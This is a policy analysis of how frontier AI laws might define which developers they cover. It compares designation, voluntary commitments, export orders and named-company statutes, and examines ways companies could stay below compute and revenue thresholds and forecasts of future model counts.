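Britain already has a detailed procedure for regulating a few large technology companies, which it could draw on if it legislates on frontier AI. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company must then follow rules that the CMA writes for it.

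The company's corporate group must have more than £25 billion in global turnover or more than £1 billion in UK turnover over a twelve-month period. The CMA must also find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, and a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses rely on it. The activity must be linked to the UK.

Turnover is easy to check, but it can only rule some companies out. The CMA has to investigate the other criteria, looking at least five years ahead when it assesses market power. It publishes its proposed decision and consults on it before deciding, normally within nine months. A designation lasts five years unless the CMA ends it sooner, and the company can challenge it before a specialist tribunal.

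The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google's search services, on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. The designation covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini AI assistant. Later that month, the CMA also designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

A frontier AI law could keep this procedure and replace the conditions, perhaps along these lines:

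| Condition in the digital markets law | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
| --- | --- |
| The activity is linked to the UK | People or businesses in the UK can use the model |
| Group turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | A lower turnover figure, or a minimum amount of spending on AI development |
| Substantial and entrenched market power | A model above a compute or capability threshold |
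| A position of strategic significance | Use by essential services, or abilities close to those of the best models |

The existing turnover thresholds would be too high for a new laboratory to meet, and Anthropic's revenue shows how easily they could exclude an important one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion in mid-February 2026 and $47 billion in May. If sales grew throughout, Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to the end of May was at most about $24 billion, or roughly £18 billion. That is below the global threshold, even though the company had judged one of its models too dangerous for general release two months earlier. Anthropic might still have met the UK threshold, depending on its British sales.

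Market power would also be the wrong condition to keep, because it doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a company's models are. A company with 2% of the market can build a dangerous model.

The procedure's other weakness is that it is slow. Nine months is reasonable for investigating a search engine that has led its market for two decades, but an AI developer could release several models in that time. A version for frontier AI would need either a much shorter investigation or temporary duties that begin as soon as the investigation opens. The slower process does give companies published criteria, a reasoned decision and an appeal, none of which comes with an agreement or a letter.

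### Voluntary commitments from listed companies

The American government began by naming individual companies. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. Among other things, they agreed to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits.

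The White House chose the companies, but most of the commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. A signatory could therefore release a weaker model without breaking those commitments. This definition named models to compare against, unlike the British one, so it was clearer in 2023 but soon went out of date.

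Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, Cohere, Adobe and Salesforce, and Apple followed in July 2024. By then the list was a poor guide to who was building frontier models. Adobe and Salesforce were large software companies with a commercial interest in AI, but they hardly competed with OpenAI in building general-purpose models. Inflection had largely stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

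Both 2023 lists also omitted xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days before the White House event. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. A statute based on the July 2023 list would have covered Inflection, but it would not have covered xAI until Congress amended it.

The UK and South Korea drew up a wider list in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. This time xAI signed, as did the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek, which released R1 eight months later, did not sign.

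The commitments were quick to arrange and gave officials working relationships with the main developers. They probably also influenced later laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act require safety frameworks like those some companies had already published voluntarily. However, companies faced no fine for ignoring their commitments, and the commitments didn't cover companies that hadn't signed.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

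In June 2026 the US government went from making requests to issuing an order. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic deny both models to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the Congressional Research Service.

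The order covered people inside the country because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards, and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were US citizens, so it switched off both models for everyone.

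The Commerce Department did not legally need a definition of a frontier developer to issue the Anthropic order. It can tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product by sending what it calls an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer sees the order as consistent with the department's growing use of such letters, but says that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. A competitor with an equally capable model would have had no new duty until it received its own order.

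On 26 June the department let Anthropic give a limited group of approved users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Sobhan reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

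After the dispute, Anthropic therefore had duties like those in a frontier AI law, but these duties applied to only one company and had no published limits. The word "circumstances" could mean almost anything. The arrangement also covers models that Anthropic has not yet built, whatever they can do. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would require a specific finding of risk and would expire.

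If the danger was as serious as the department believed, the speed was an advantage, because a nine-month investigation would have left a model with broken safeguards on sale. But the order also cut off American customers, whom it was not meant to affect. It cut off British customers too, so Reynolds's policy of avoiding frontier AI legislation cannot protect Britain from decisions made in Washington.

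ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also treats the order as de facto licensing. ARI supports powers to stop a release, but wants a clear procedure for using them so that the consequences do not depend on "political whims". The Congressional Research Service reports a similar concern that the process behind the reversal was opaque and would not help the industry attract investment.

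The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department had announced that it was designating the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department made two designations under separate statutes, and Anthropic sued and won in part. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, ruling that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and administrative law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

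None of this proves that the earlier dispute influenced the Commerce Department. But without criteria set in advance, outsiders may be unable to tell a justified order from a retaliatory one. If a law had already stated what made a model too risky to export, they could have compared Fable 5 with competing models and judged whether the government was treating Anthropic fairly.

Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court. HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster results by cooperating than by litigating, which is probably good advice for a company losing sales every day. But if companies cooperate instead of suing, courts may seldom get the chance to rule on what the government can demand.

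### American statutes that name a company

Congress could avoid some of these problems by naming companies in a statute, which at least requires a public vote. But the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing a *bill of attainder*, a law that declares a particular person guilty and punishes them without a trial. In 1946, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three named federal employees whom members of Congress had accused of subversion.

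A law that names someone is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes them. Courts ask whether the burden resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, whether it reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment, and whether the record shows that lawmakers meant to punish.

The Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky tested this limit in court after Congress banned federal agencies from using its products in 2017. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban the following year. Although the law named Kaspersky, the court found that its purpose was to protect government computers from Russian interference, and the company could still sell to everyone else. The court also said Congress did not have to deal with every risky supplier at once.

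Huawei lost a similar case in 2020. Congress had barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies, and from contracting with businesses that used it in important systems. A federal court in Texas held that this law, too, was a precaution rather than a punishment. The burden was heavier than Kaspersky's because it affected Huawei's sales to private companies, but Huawei could still do business in the United States.

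Companies sometimes win court challenges to laws that target them. In 2000 New York passed a law that barred the electricity company Consolidated Edison from charging its customers for the costs of an outage at one of its nuclear plants. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002 because the legislature had singled out the company and punished it for what lawmakers considered past carelessness.

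The most relevant example for AI is the 2024 law on TikTok, which named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. It banned American app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless ByteDance sold it. The law also let the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary if their owners had more than a million monthly users and the president found a significant threat to national security. Before designating an app, the president had to give public notice and send Congress a report.

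The law named the company Congress was worried about and set criteria for later ones. It also gave later companies more protection than TikTok got, since Congress had decided TikTok's case itself. The appeals court in Washington rejected the attainder argument in December 2024, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next month, ruling only on free speech.

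These cases suggest that Congress could name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a law requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. Those duties are clearly meant to prevent harm, and they let the companies keep selling their models. A law that banned one developer's products because its AI agents had hacked someone would be much riskier constitutionally, particularly if its sponsors said the company deserved it. Either law would also face other constitutional objections, including on free speech grounds.

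The ban on bills of attainder constrains legislatures, so it offers little protection against a letter from the Commerce Department. A company that receives one needs other arguments, such as the administrative law and due process claims that Anthropic made against the Defense Department.

Britain has no equivalent ban, so Parliament could name a company in legislation. But a government bill that treats one private interest differently from others of the same kind may be a "hybrid bill", which allows those it affects to petition Parliament and argue their case before a committee. A bill listing four AI developers could easily raise the question of whether it is hybrid, while one with a general threshold would not.

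### What a list gains and loses

Naming companies in a statute can make it clear who is covered without anyone having to count FLOP or divide up spending, but it provides certainty only if the government enforces the law. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok ban in 2025, so for months TikTok's future depended on him despite the clear text. A list also has to cover subsidiaries and successors, as the TikTok law did, or a developer could avoid it by moving its models to a new company.

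Lobbying is harder to avoid with a list than with a threshold. A developer that wants to escape a compute threshold has to argue for a different number, which would also exempt its rivals, whereas a developer on a list can ask legislators to remove only its name. Companies may also lobby to be included if the list brings benefits. For example, smaller firms had good reason to want the same access as the three laboratories that commented on the White House's unpublished framework.

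Designation reduces these problems but does not remove them. An authority can add a newcomer in months, while a legislature might take years, and a court can check the authority's decision against the criteria. The authority can still be slow, or reluctant to designate a company whose cooperation it needs. Requiring companies to notify the authority when they pass a threshold would help, because the authority would not have to find every newcomer itself.

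For frontier AI, it is probably best to name companies by applying a general test and publishing the results. The law would set the criteria, companies that met them would notify the authority, and the authority would publish the names of the companies it designated. An emergency power could work alongside this if officials gave reasons for each order, and if each order expired after a few weeks and could be appealed. Officials could then act within hours against a dangerous model, but they would have to justify their choice of company to a court.

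## How a developer could stay outside a definition

Any threshold gives a company slightly above it a reason to get slightly below it. A developer that trains a model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations falls under the laws of three states, while one that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 does not, though the two models would be almost identical. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because the full burden of the duties applies at once instead of growing with size.

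### When it pays to stay below

Suppose a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but could stop at 9.9 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the extra operations cost about $15 million. If the company expects the larger model to earn $25 million more, it gains $10 million from the extra scale before paying for the duties. It will therefore train the larger model if the duties cost $3 million, and the smaller one if they cost $15 million.

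A company planning to use 5 × 10^26 operations would lose far more by staying under the threshold. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 would save it about $280 million in compute, but if the larger model would earn $600 million more, the company would be $320 million worse off, which is more than twenty times a $15 million compliance cost. (The earnings and compliance figures are invented.) Companies whose plans put them just over the threshold therefore have the strongest incentive to stay under it.

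The incentive to stay outside a definition also depends on the tier. A frontier developer with little revenue has such light duties in California that it has hardly any reason to avoid the compute threshold. It has more reason to avoid the revenue threshold as its sales approach that level. A frontier developer with sales of $510 million and a profit margin of 20% could turn away $10 million of business and lose only $2 million in profit. If the upper tier's duties cost $5 million a year, the developer would save $3 million, and any company with the same margin and duties would save money if its sales were below $525 million. A fast-growing company would be turning away customers it needs next year, so this approach suits firms that have stopped growing.

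A company might also break the law. New York's maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so three violations cost at most $7 million. In the first example, a developer that cared only about money and faced a $15 million compliance bill would lose less money by paying those fines than by complying or training the smaller model. Low fines reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold only because they reduce the incentive to obey the law.

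### Which operations count

A company can lower its official total without changing its model if the rules let it leave some operations out. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's abilities. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so the two costs are hard to separate. DeepSeek broke no rule, but a law that accepted such narrow figures would encourage companies to move work into exempt stages.

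Casper and colleagues would therefore count all the compute a developer spends on a project, including compute spent on teacher models and on versions it abandons. They would exclude open resources that the developer gets free from others and work that only reduces risks to society. The second exception is meant to avoid penalising safety work, and a developer would have to justify it in an itemised report that others can audit.

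Casper and colleagues disagree with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, about how developers should count computation. By their account, the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training, leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches, and letting the method vary with the context. They agree that companies may use reasonable estimates, but argue that the Forum's other recommendations would let developers leave much of their work out of the count.

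Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model with 3 × 10^25 operations each and releases the best. The Forum's method counts 3 × 10^25 operations, and the broader method counts 3 × 10^26. The best of ten versions is probably much weaker than a single model trained with ten times the compute, so the Forum's count is a better guide to what the released model can do, and I think a law that classifies models should lean towards it. The broader count is harder to game. It is also a better guide to the company's resources, so I think a law that classifies companies should lean towards that count instead.

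Casper and colleagues wrote before the European Commission published its guidelines, but their principles would often produce a different total.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Counted if the developer trained it for the project |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Not counted | Counted if they belong to the project |
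| Auxiliary models, such as reward models | Not counted | Counted |
| Making publicly accessible synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted if someone else made it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Not counted | Not counted if it only reduces risk |

The fourth row matters because a developer could publish its own data or a half-trained model and then treat it as a free public resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in the six months or so before the project began.

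### Building on an existing model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to make a model more capable without crossing a threshold. In its simplest example, a developer has a model just below the threshold. Training a larger one from scratch would bring the developer under the law, so it gives the existing model a second large round of general training and calls this fine-tuning. Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold.

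Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all of it, because people fine-tune models constantly. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls with roughly the 0.15 power of compute. They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest that clearly stands out from random variation, and the compute needed for it is:

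0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original, or 14.4% more

This rule also leaves a small gap, because a developer could pre-train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, add 14%, and finish at about 1.08 × 10^26 without crossing the legal threshold. California, New York and Illinois instead count everything the developer adds. They can do this without covering thousands of hobbyists, because a person counts as a frontier developer only for computing power they have used or intend to use themselves. The EU's one-third rule for modifiers is more lenient than either approach.

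Two companies could still split a training run. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used 10^26 itself. The New York State Senate's amended act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a split the companies planned together would probably count as one developer's work, while an ordinary sale probably would not.

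Other techniques reduce the compute a developer needs for training. In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, and the larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20% to 76%, and would lower the American threshold for such models to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25. They would also count heavy use of inference. They estimate that a model that uses a hundred to a thousand times more compute than usual on each answer can match one trained with about a hundred times more compute.

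I doubt these adjustments would work well in a statute, because a regulator would have to know which techniques a company used and maintain a discount for each. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure the savings. They also say that the inference loophole might matter less than expected, because using extra compute for every answer makes a model more expensive to run, but that it could become more relevant in future.

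### Distillation and the unreleased teacher

Distillation is the most useful of these techniques for avoiding a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it cuts training compute by up to a factor of 10, and they would lower the thresholds to match, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. But in one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed only 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Several of their other examples compare model size rather than training compute.

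A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it secret, and sell only a student model below it. This might work in the EU, where the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total and the Act mostly covers models on the market. But the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, so the Act could still cover the teacher.

California's definition would still cover the company, because it became a frontier developer when it started training the teacher. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the company would not have to publish a report on the model people use.

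As a second remedy, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold. This would cover a company that distils a competitor's model. The accounting rules of Casper and colleagues would mostly miss such a company, because if the competitor's model is closed, the company would count the compute behind its queries but not the compute the competitor used for training.

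### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in 2025. Under the RAISE Act as Governor Hochul signed it that December, a distilled model was a frontier model, however little compute its own training took, if it met three conditions:

- its teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train
- the developer had used the teacher, or its outputs, in a "supervised learning technique" to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities
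- the student's own final training run cost more than $5 million

The first version of the New York State Senate's bill had no $5 million minimum for distilled models, so someone who spent $500 distilling a large open model could have produced a model that counted as frontier. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The later minimum therefore set a compute threshold for distilled models at roughly a fourteenth of the general one.

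Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the act's distillation clause was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek under New York's rules. I don't think it would have, because the act's duties applied only to large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled models for $6 million each would have needed to make about seventeen to pass that threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for a large developer, but in the statute that figure only helped determine which models counted as frontier models.

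The clause also covered a student model only if its teacher qualified. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations, so a student of any known model would have fallen outside the clause. A student of that student would have fallen outside it too, because the first teacher in the chain had to qualify through its own compute and cost.

The clause would have mattered more for the largest American laboratories. A company that had spent $300 million on a frontier model and then distilled it into a smaller one for $8 million would have needed a safety protocol for both. Covering the smaller model was a gain because such models are heavily used and can inherit dangerous abilities.

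The amendments based on SB 53 removed the clause in March 2026 when they replaced the act's text. After Hochul first proposed that rewrite, one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that "they just let China off the hook". City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) does not list the clause among the provisions the sponsors won back.

Hochul justified the rewrite in general terms, objecting in her signing memo that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This objection could apply to the distillation clause, because people could dispute whether a student model has "similar or equivalent capabilities". But the passages the law firm quotes do not mention distillation.

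Industry groups had opposed the bill more broadly. The AI Alliance (2025), an association for open-source AI, wrote to the legislature in June that duties on AI "derived from frontier models" could lead developers to restrict the open releases that start-ups depend on. Lapowsky's sources said that the governor's rewrite went further than New York's own technology lobby had requested. One guessed that attack advertisements from an industry-funded political group had frightened the governor. The governor's spokesperson said that campaign donations do not affect decisions.

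The most likely explanation is that SB 53 had no such clause and the sponsors used their bargaining power on other provisions. From January 2028, New York's new AI office must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. It could use the report to propose a better version, which would cover any company that spends more than a few million dollars on distilling a frontier model, without also requiring $100 million in total spending.

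### Revenue, spending and corporate structure

The affiliate rule stops a large company from hiding its revenue by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary, but it does not cover independent resellers. For example, if a laboratory's revenue is the $200 million a year it earns by licensing its model to an unrelated company, and that company sells access to the public for $700 million, the laboratory stays in California's lower tier because its own revenue is below $500 million.

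The first version of the RAISE Act had a stronger rule for companies that design their structure around the law. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" limited their liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. The rule applied only to liability, and legislators dropped it before passing the bill. A similar rule for deciding which companies the law covers would address the reseller case if the laboratory had set up the arrangement to avoid the threshold.

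A developer might stay below a threshold based on one calendar year by moving sales into the next. A company with sales of $510 million could delay a $15 million contract from December to January and report $495 million. It would stay in the lower tier for that year, but the contract would add to the next year's total. Delaying the contract is much less useful under a multi-year total, such as the FRONTIER Act's 36-month window, because both months usually fall inside the window.

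A developer might stay below a cost threshold by splitting training into stages, if the law counts only the last one. The first print of the RAISE Act counted compute used "in training a model", but the version that passed counted only the "final training run". If a developer spent $60 million on compute for an early stage and $80 million for a separate final one, its cost would have been $140 million under the first wording and arguably $80 million under the second. The lower figure is below the $100 million minimum.

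Casper and colleagues also note that developers can trade cost against compute. For example, a developer can pay people a lot to write data, which uses no compute, instead of generating it with a model, which costs little but uses a lot of compute. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the law covering any developer that exceeds either one. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required an ordinary frontier model to exceed both, so a developer needed to stay below only one.

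### Untested, unreleased or out of state

A developer can stay outside a capability trigger by testing its models poorly or not at all. The main remedy is to require testing, but the wording of a reporting duty also helps. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot delay a report by declining to reach a conclusion, although the deadline never starts if it does not learn the facts.

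Internal use is a larger gap under New York's amended act than it was under the original law. The original law counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, so a developer needed a safety protocol before using a new model internally. The amended act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. Large frontier developers must still manage the risks of internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less can use its best model only internally and publish nothing about it, though it must report serious incidents.

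A developer that moves to avoid a state's law would usually have to give up its customers there too. New York's act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it still covers a model trained in Texas if New Yorkers can use it. California's law, SB 53, has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws do not apply elsewhere. A developer with no office or customers in California would therefore have a fair argument that SB 53 does not apply to it.

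The table matches each gap to a legal answer.

| Way to stay outside | Legal answer | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add compute after the first run | Count compute cumulatively | Methods that need less compute |
| Avoid duties until training ends | Cover anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model | Plans that the developer conceals |
| Split a run between companies | Treat persons "acting in concert" as one | An ordinary sale of a half-trained model |
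| Distil a covered model | Cover the student because of its teacher | Students of secret teachers |
| Put revenue in another company | Add affiliates' revenue | Independent resellers |
| Move income or spending to another year | Use a multi-year window | Totals that stay just below the line |
| Relabel costs | Require itemised, audited accounts | Honest disputes over shared costs |
| Avoid testing | Require tests above a low threshold | Models below that threshold |
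| Keep the model internal | Attach duties to training and internal use | Small developers, in the state laws |
| Leave the state | Cover any model that people in the state use | Models the company withholds there |

The second answer depends on what a developer "intends to use", and a large run leaves plenty of evidence of that intent, such as chip reservations and the number of tokens the developer prepared. A company also cannot easily lose its status later. Acheson and Epstein (2025), in *California SB 53*, advise that a frontier developer keeps its duties for a model even if the developer later uses less compute than the threshold.

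### French firms and American banks

Companies in other fields respond to thresholds. Between 1995 and 2007, many French labour laws, including one that required a works council, applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that firms in those years clustered just below the threshold, with more than twice as many at 49 employees as at 50. They estimated that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

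Some of those firms may have under-reported their staff, since Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much weaker pattern in payroll records than in the figures firms gave on their tax returns. Developers could likewise under-report their compute, because they estimate their own totals.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, gave American banks a similar incentive by putting stricter supervision on those with $50 billion or more in assets. New York Community Bancorp told investors it was managing its size to stay below that figure. It ended 2015 with $50.3 billion, 2016 with $48.9 billion and 2017 with $49.1 billion. The brief excess did not trigger the stricter supervision because regulators used an average over four quarters. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in May 2018, and the bank ended that year with $51.9 billion.

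The bank is a better comparison for revenue and spending tests than for compute tests. It could sell some loans and keep much the same business, just as a company might postpone a contract. A developer can also end a training run slightly early, but if its competitors are training models five times larger, staying below a fixed compute threshold will soon leave it with a much worse product. The French pattern is visible only because there are thousands of firms. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers, two models just below 10^26 operations could easily be a coincidence.

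### What AI developers have done

For AI, the evidence so far is more about how developers could avoid a definition than about whether they have done so. Pistillo and Villalobos describe possible methods, and their examples of saving compute come from ordinary research, not from attempts to escape a law.

Distillation is common. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had reported over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts that it judged to be attempts by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to distil its models. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to lawmakers in February 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. But Toner describes the goal as training models to compete with the American ones, and a company would distil for that reason whether or not any law had a compute threshold.

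American developers also have ordinary commercial reasons for making smaller models. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because new post-training methods gave better returns, and companies sell "mini" models because they are cheaper and faster to run. None of these cases is a documented example of a developer deliberately staying below a legal threshold.

Stronger evidence would be a training plan that changed because of the law. For example, a company might reserve chips and prepare data for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then stop at 9.8 × 10^25 while the model was still improving. Outsiders would see only a model slightly below the threshold, but a regulator could ask developers that finish within, say, 20% of a threshold for their original training plans.

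## New firms, growing firms and the revision of thresholds

A company can come under a frontier AI law without changing its behaviour. Computing gets cheaper, start-ups grow, and last year's best model becomes ordinary, but the threshold in the statute stays the same until someone amends it.

### What a fixed compute threshold covers over time

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. If a dollar buys 35% more operations each year, the same run would cost about $21 million in 2028 and $6 million in 2032. A start-up could pay the 2032 price out of an early funding round, so a threshold meant for a handful of companies would cover many more.

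Better training methods create the opposite problem. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 1.2 × 10^24, for roughly $260,000. The law would not cover that developer. A fixed threshold therefore becomes both over-inclusive and under-inclusive over time.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3 as such even though it falls below the EU's fixed compute threshold. ESM3 works with protein data, and its developer trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on Annex XIII, which lists the kinds of input and output a model handles among the criteria for designation. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, which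 is debatable for a model that mainly designs proteins.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which one estimate had growing 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, which produced a median of about 4.1. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.

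Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, each size class received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute as the class of models a tenth as large. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 90% of the total. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would usually use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Their program drew models at random until it had used up the compute in each class, and they ran it 1,000 times.

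The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

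On this forecast, the American threshold of 10^26 will cover 81 models in 2028, about as many as the European threshold of 10^25 will cover in 2026. Choosing the American threshold would therefore delay the growth in coverage by about two years.

Under a relative threshold, by contrast, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 14 to 16 a year. In rough terms, if the largest run takes 16% of the year's training compute, the total is about 6.3 times the largest run. If models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of that total, together they use about 5.6 times the compute of the largest run. If they average 40% of its size, there are about 14 of them. These proportions do not depend on the size of the largest run, so the count stays flat as training runs grow.

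Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. However, they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years, so the result is weaker support for the method. Their figures are also not a direct measure of legal coverage. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and may not treat video generators as general-purpose, but it could cover companies that modify someone else's model.

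Epoch AI published a forecast a month later, based on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models published each year. It expected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The two medians for the end of 2026 are close, but both groups used the same database, so both forecasts could share its errors.

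### How the counts compare so far

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the most detailed public one, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. They come from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. Two models were above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The number of developers is a better guide than the number of models to how many companies a law covers. It should also grow more slowly, because a company that has crossed the threshold tends to cross it again.

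The Epoch AI data that CSIS cited for May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more above 10^25. Three is the lower bound of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and far below their median of 24 for the end of 2026. But the total of about eighteen is also well below the 33 on the earlier list, so the two counts can't have used the same standard of evidence.

The estimates are rough. In the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 entries as high-precision and gave no figure for eight. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an estimate it labels "likely" may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is as large as the difference between the EU and American thresholds.

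Anthropic's spending suggests that the May count was too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At Heim and Koessler's price, 1% of that buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic very likely has a model above 10^26, although the data for May listed none. The forecast may still be right, but public data can't confirm it or rule it out while developers keep their compute figures secret.

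### Laboratories with money and few sales

A different problem with a revenue test is that it can miss new AI companies, which can raise billions of dollars before they sell anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, when it had no product and no known sales. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about 2% of the $3 billion total.

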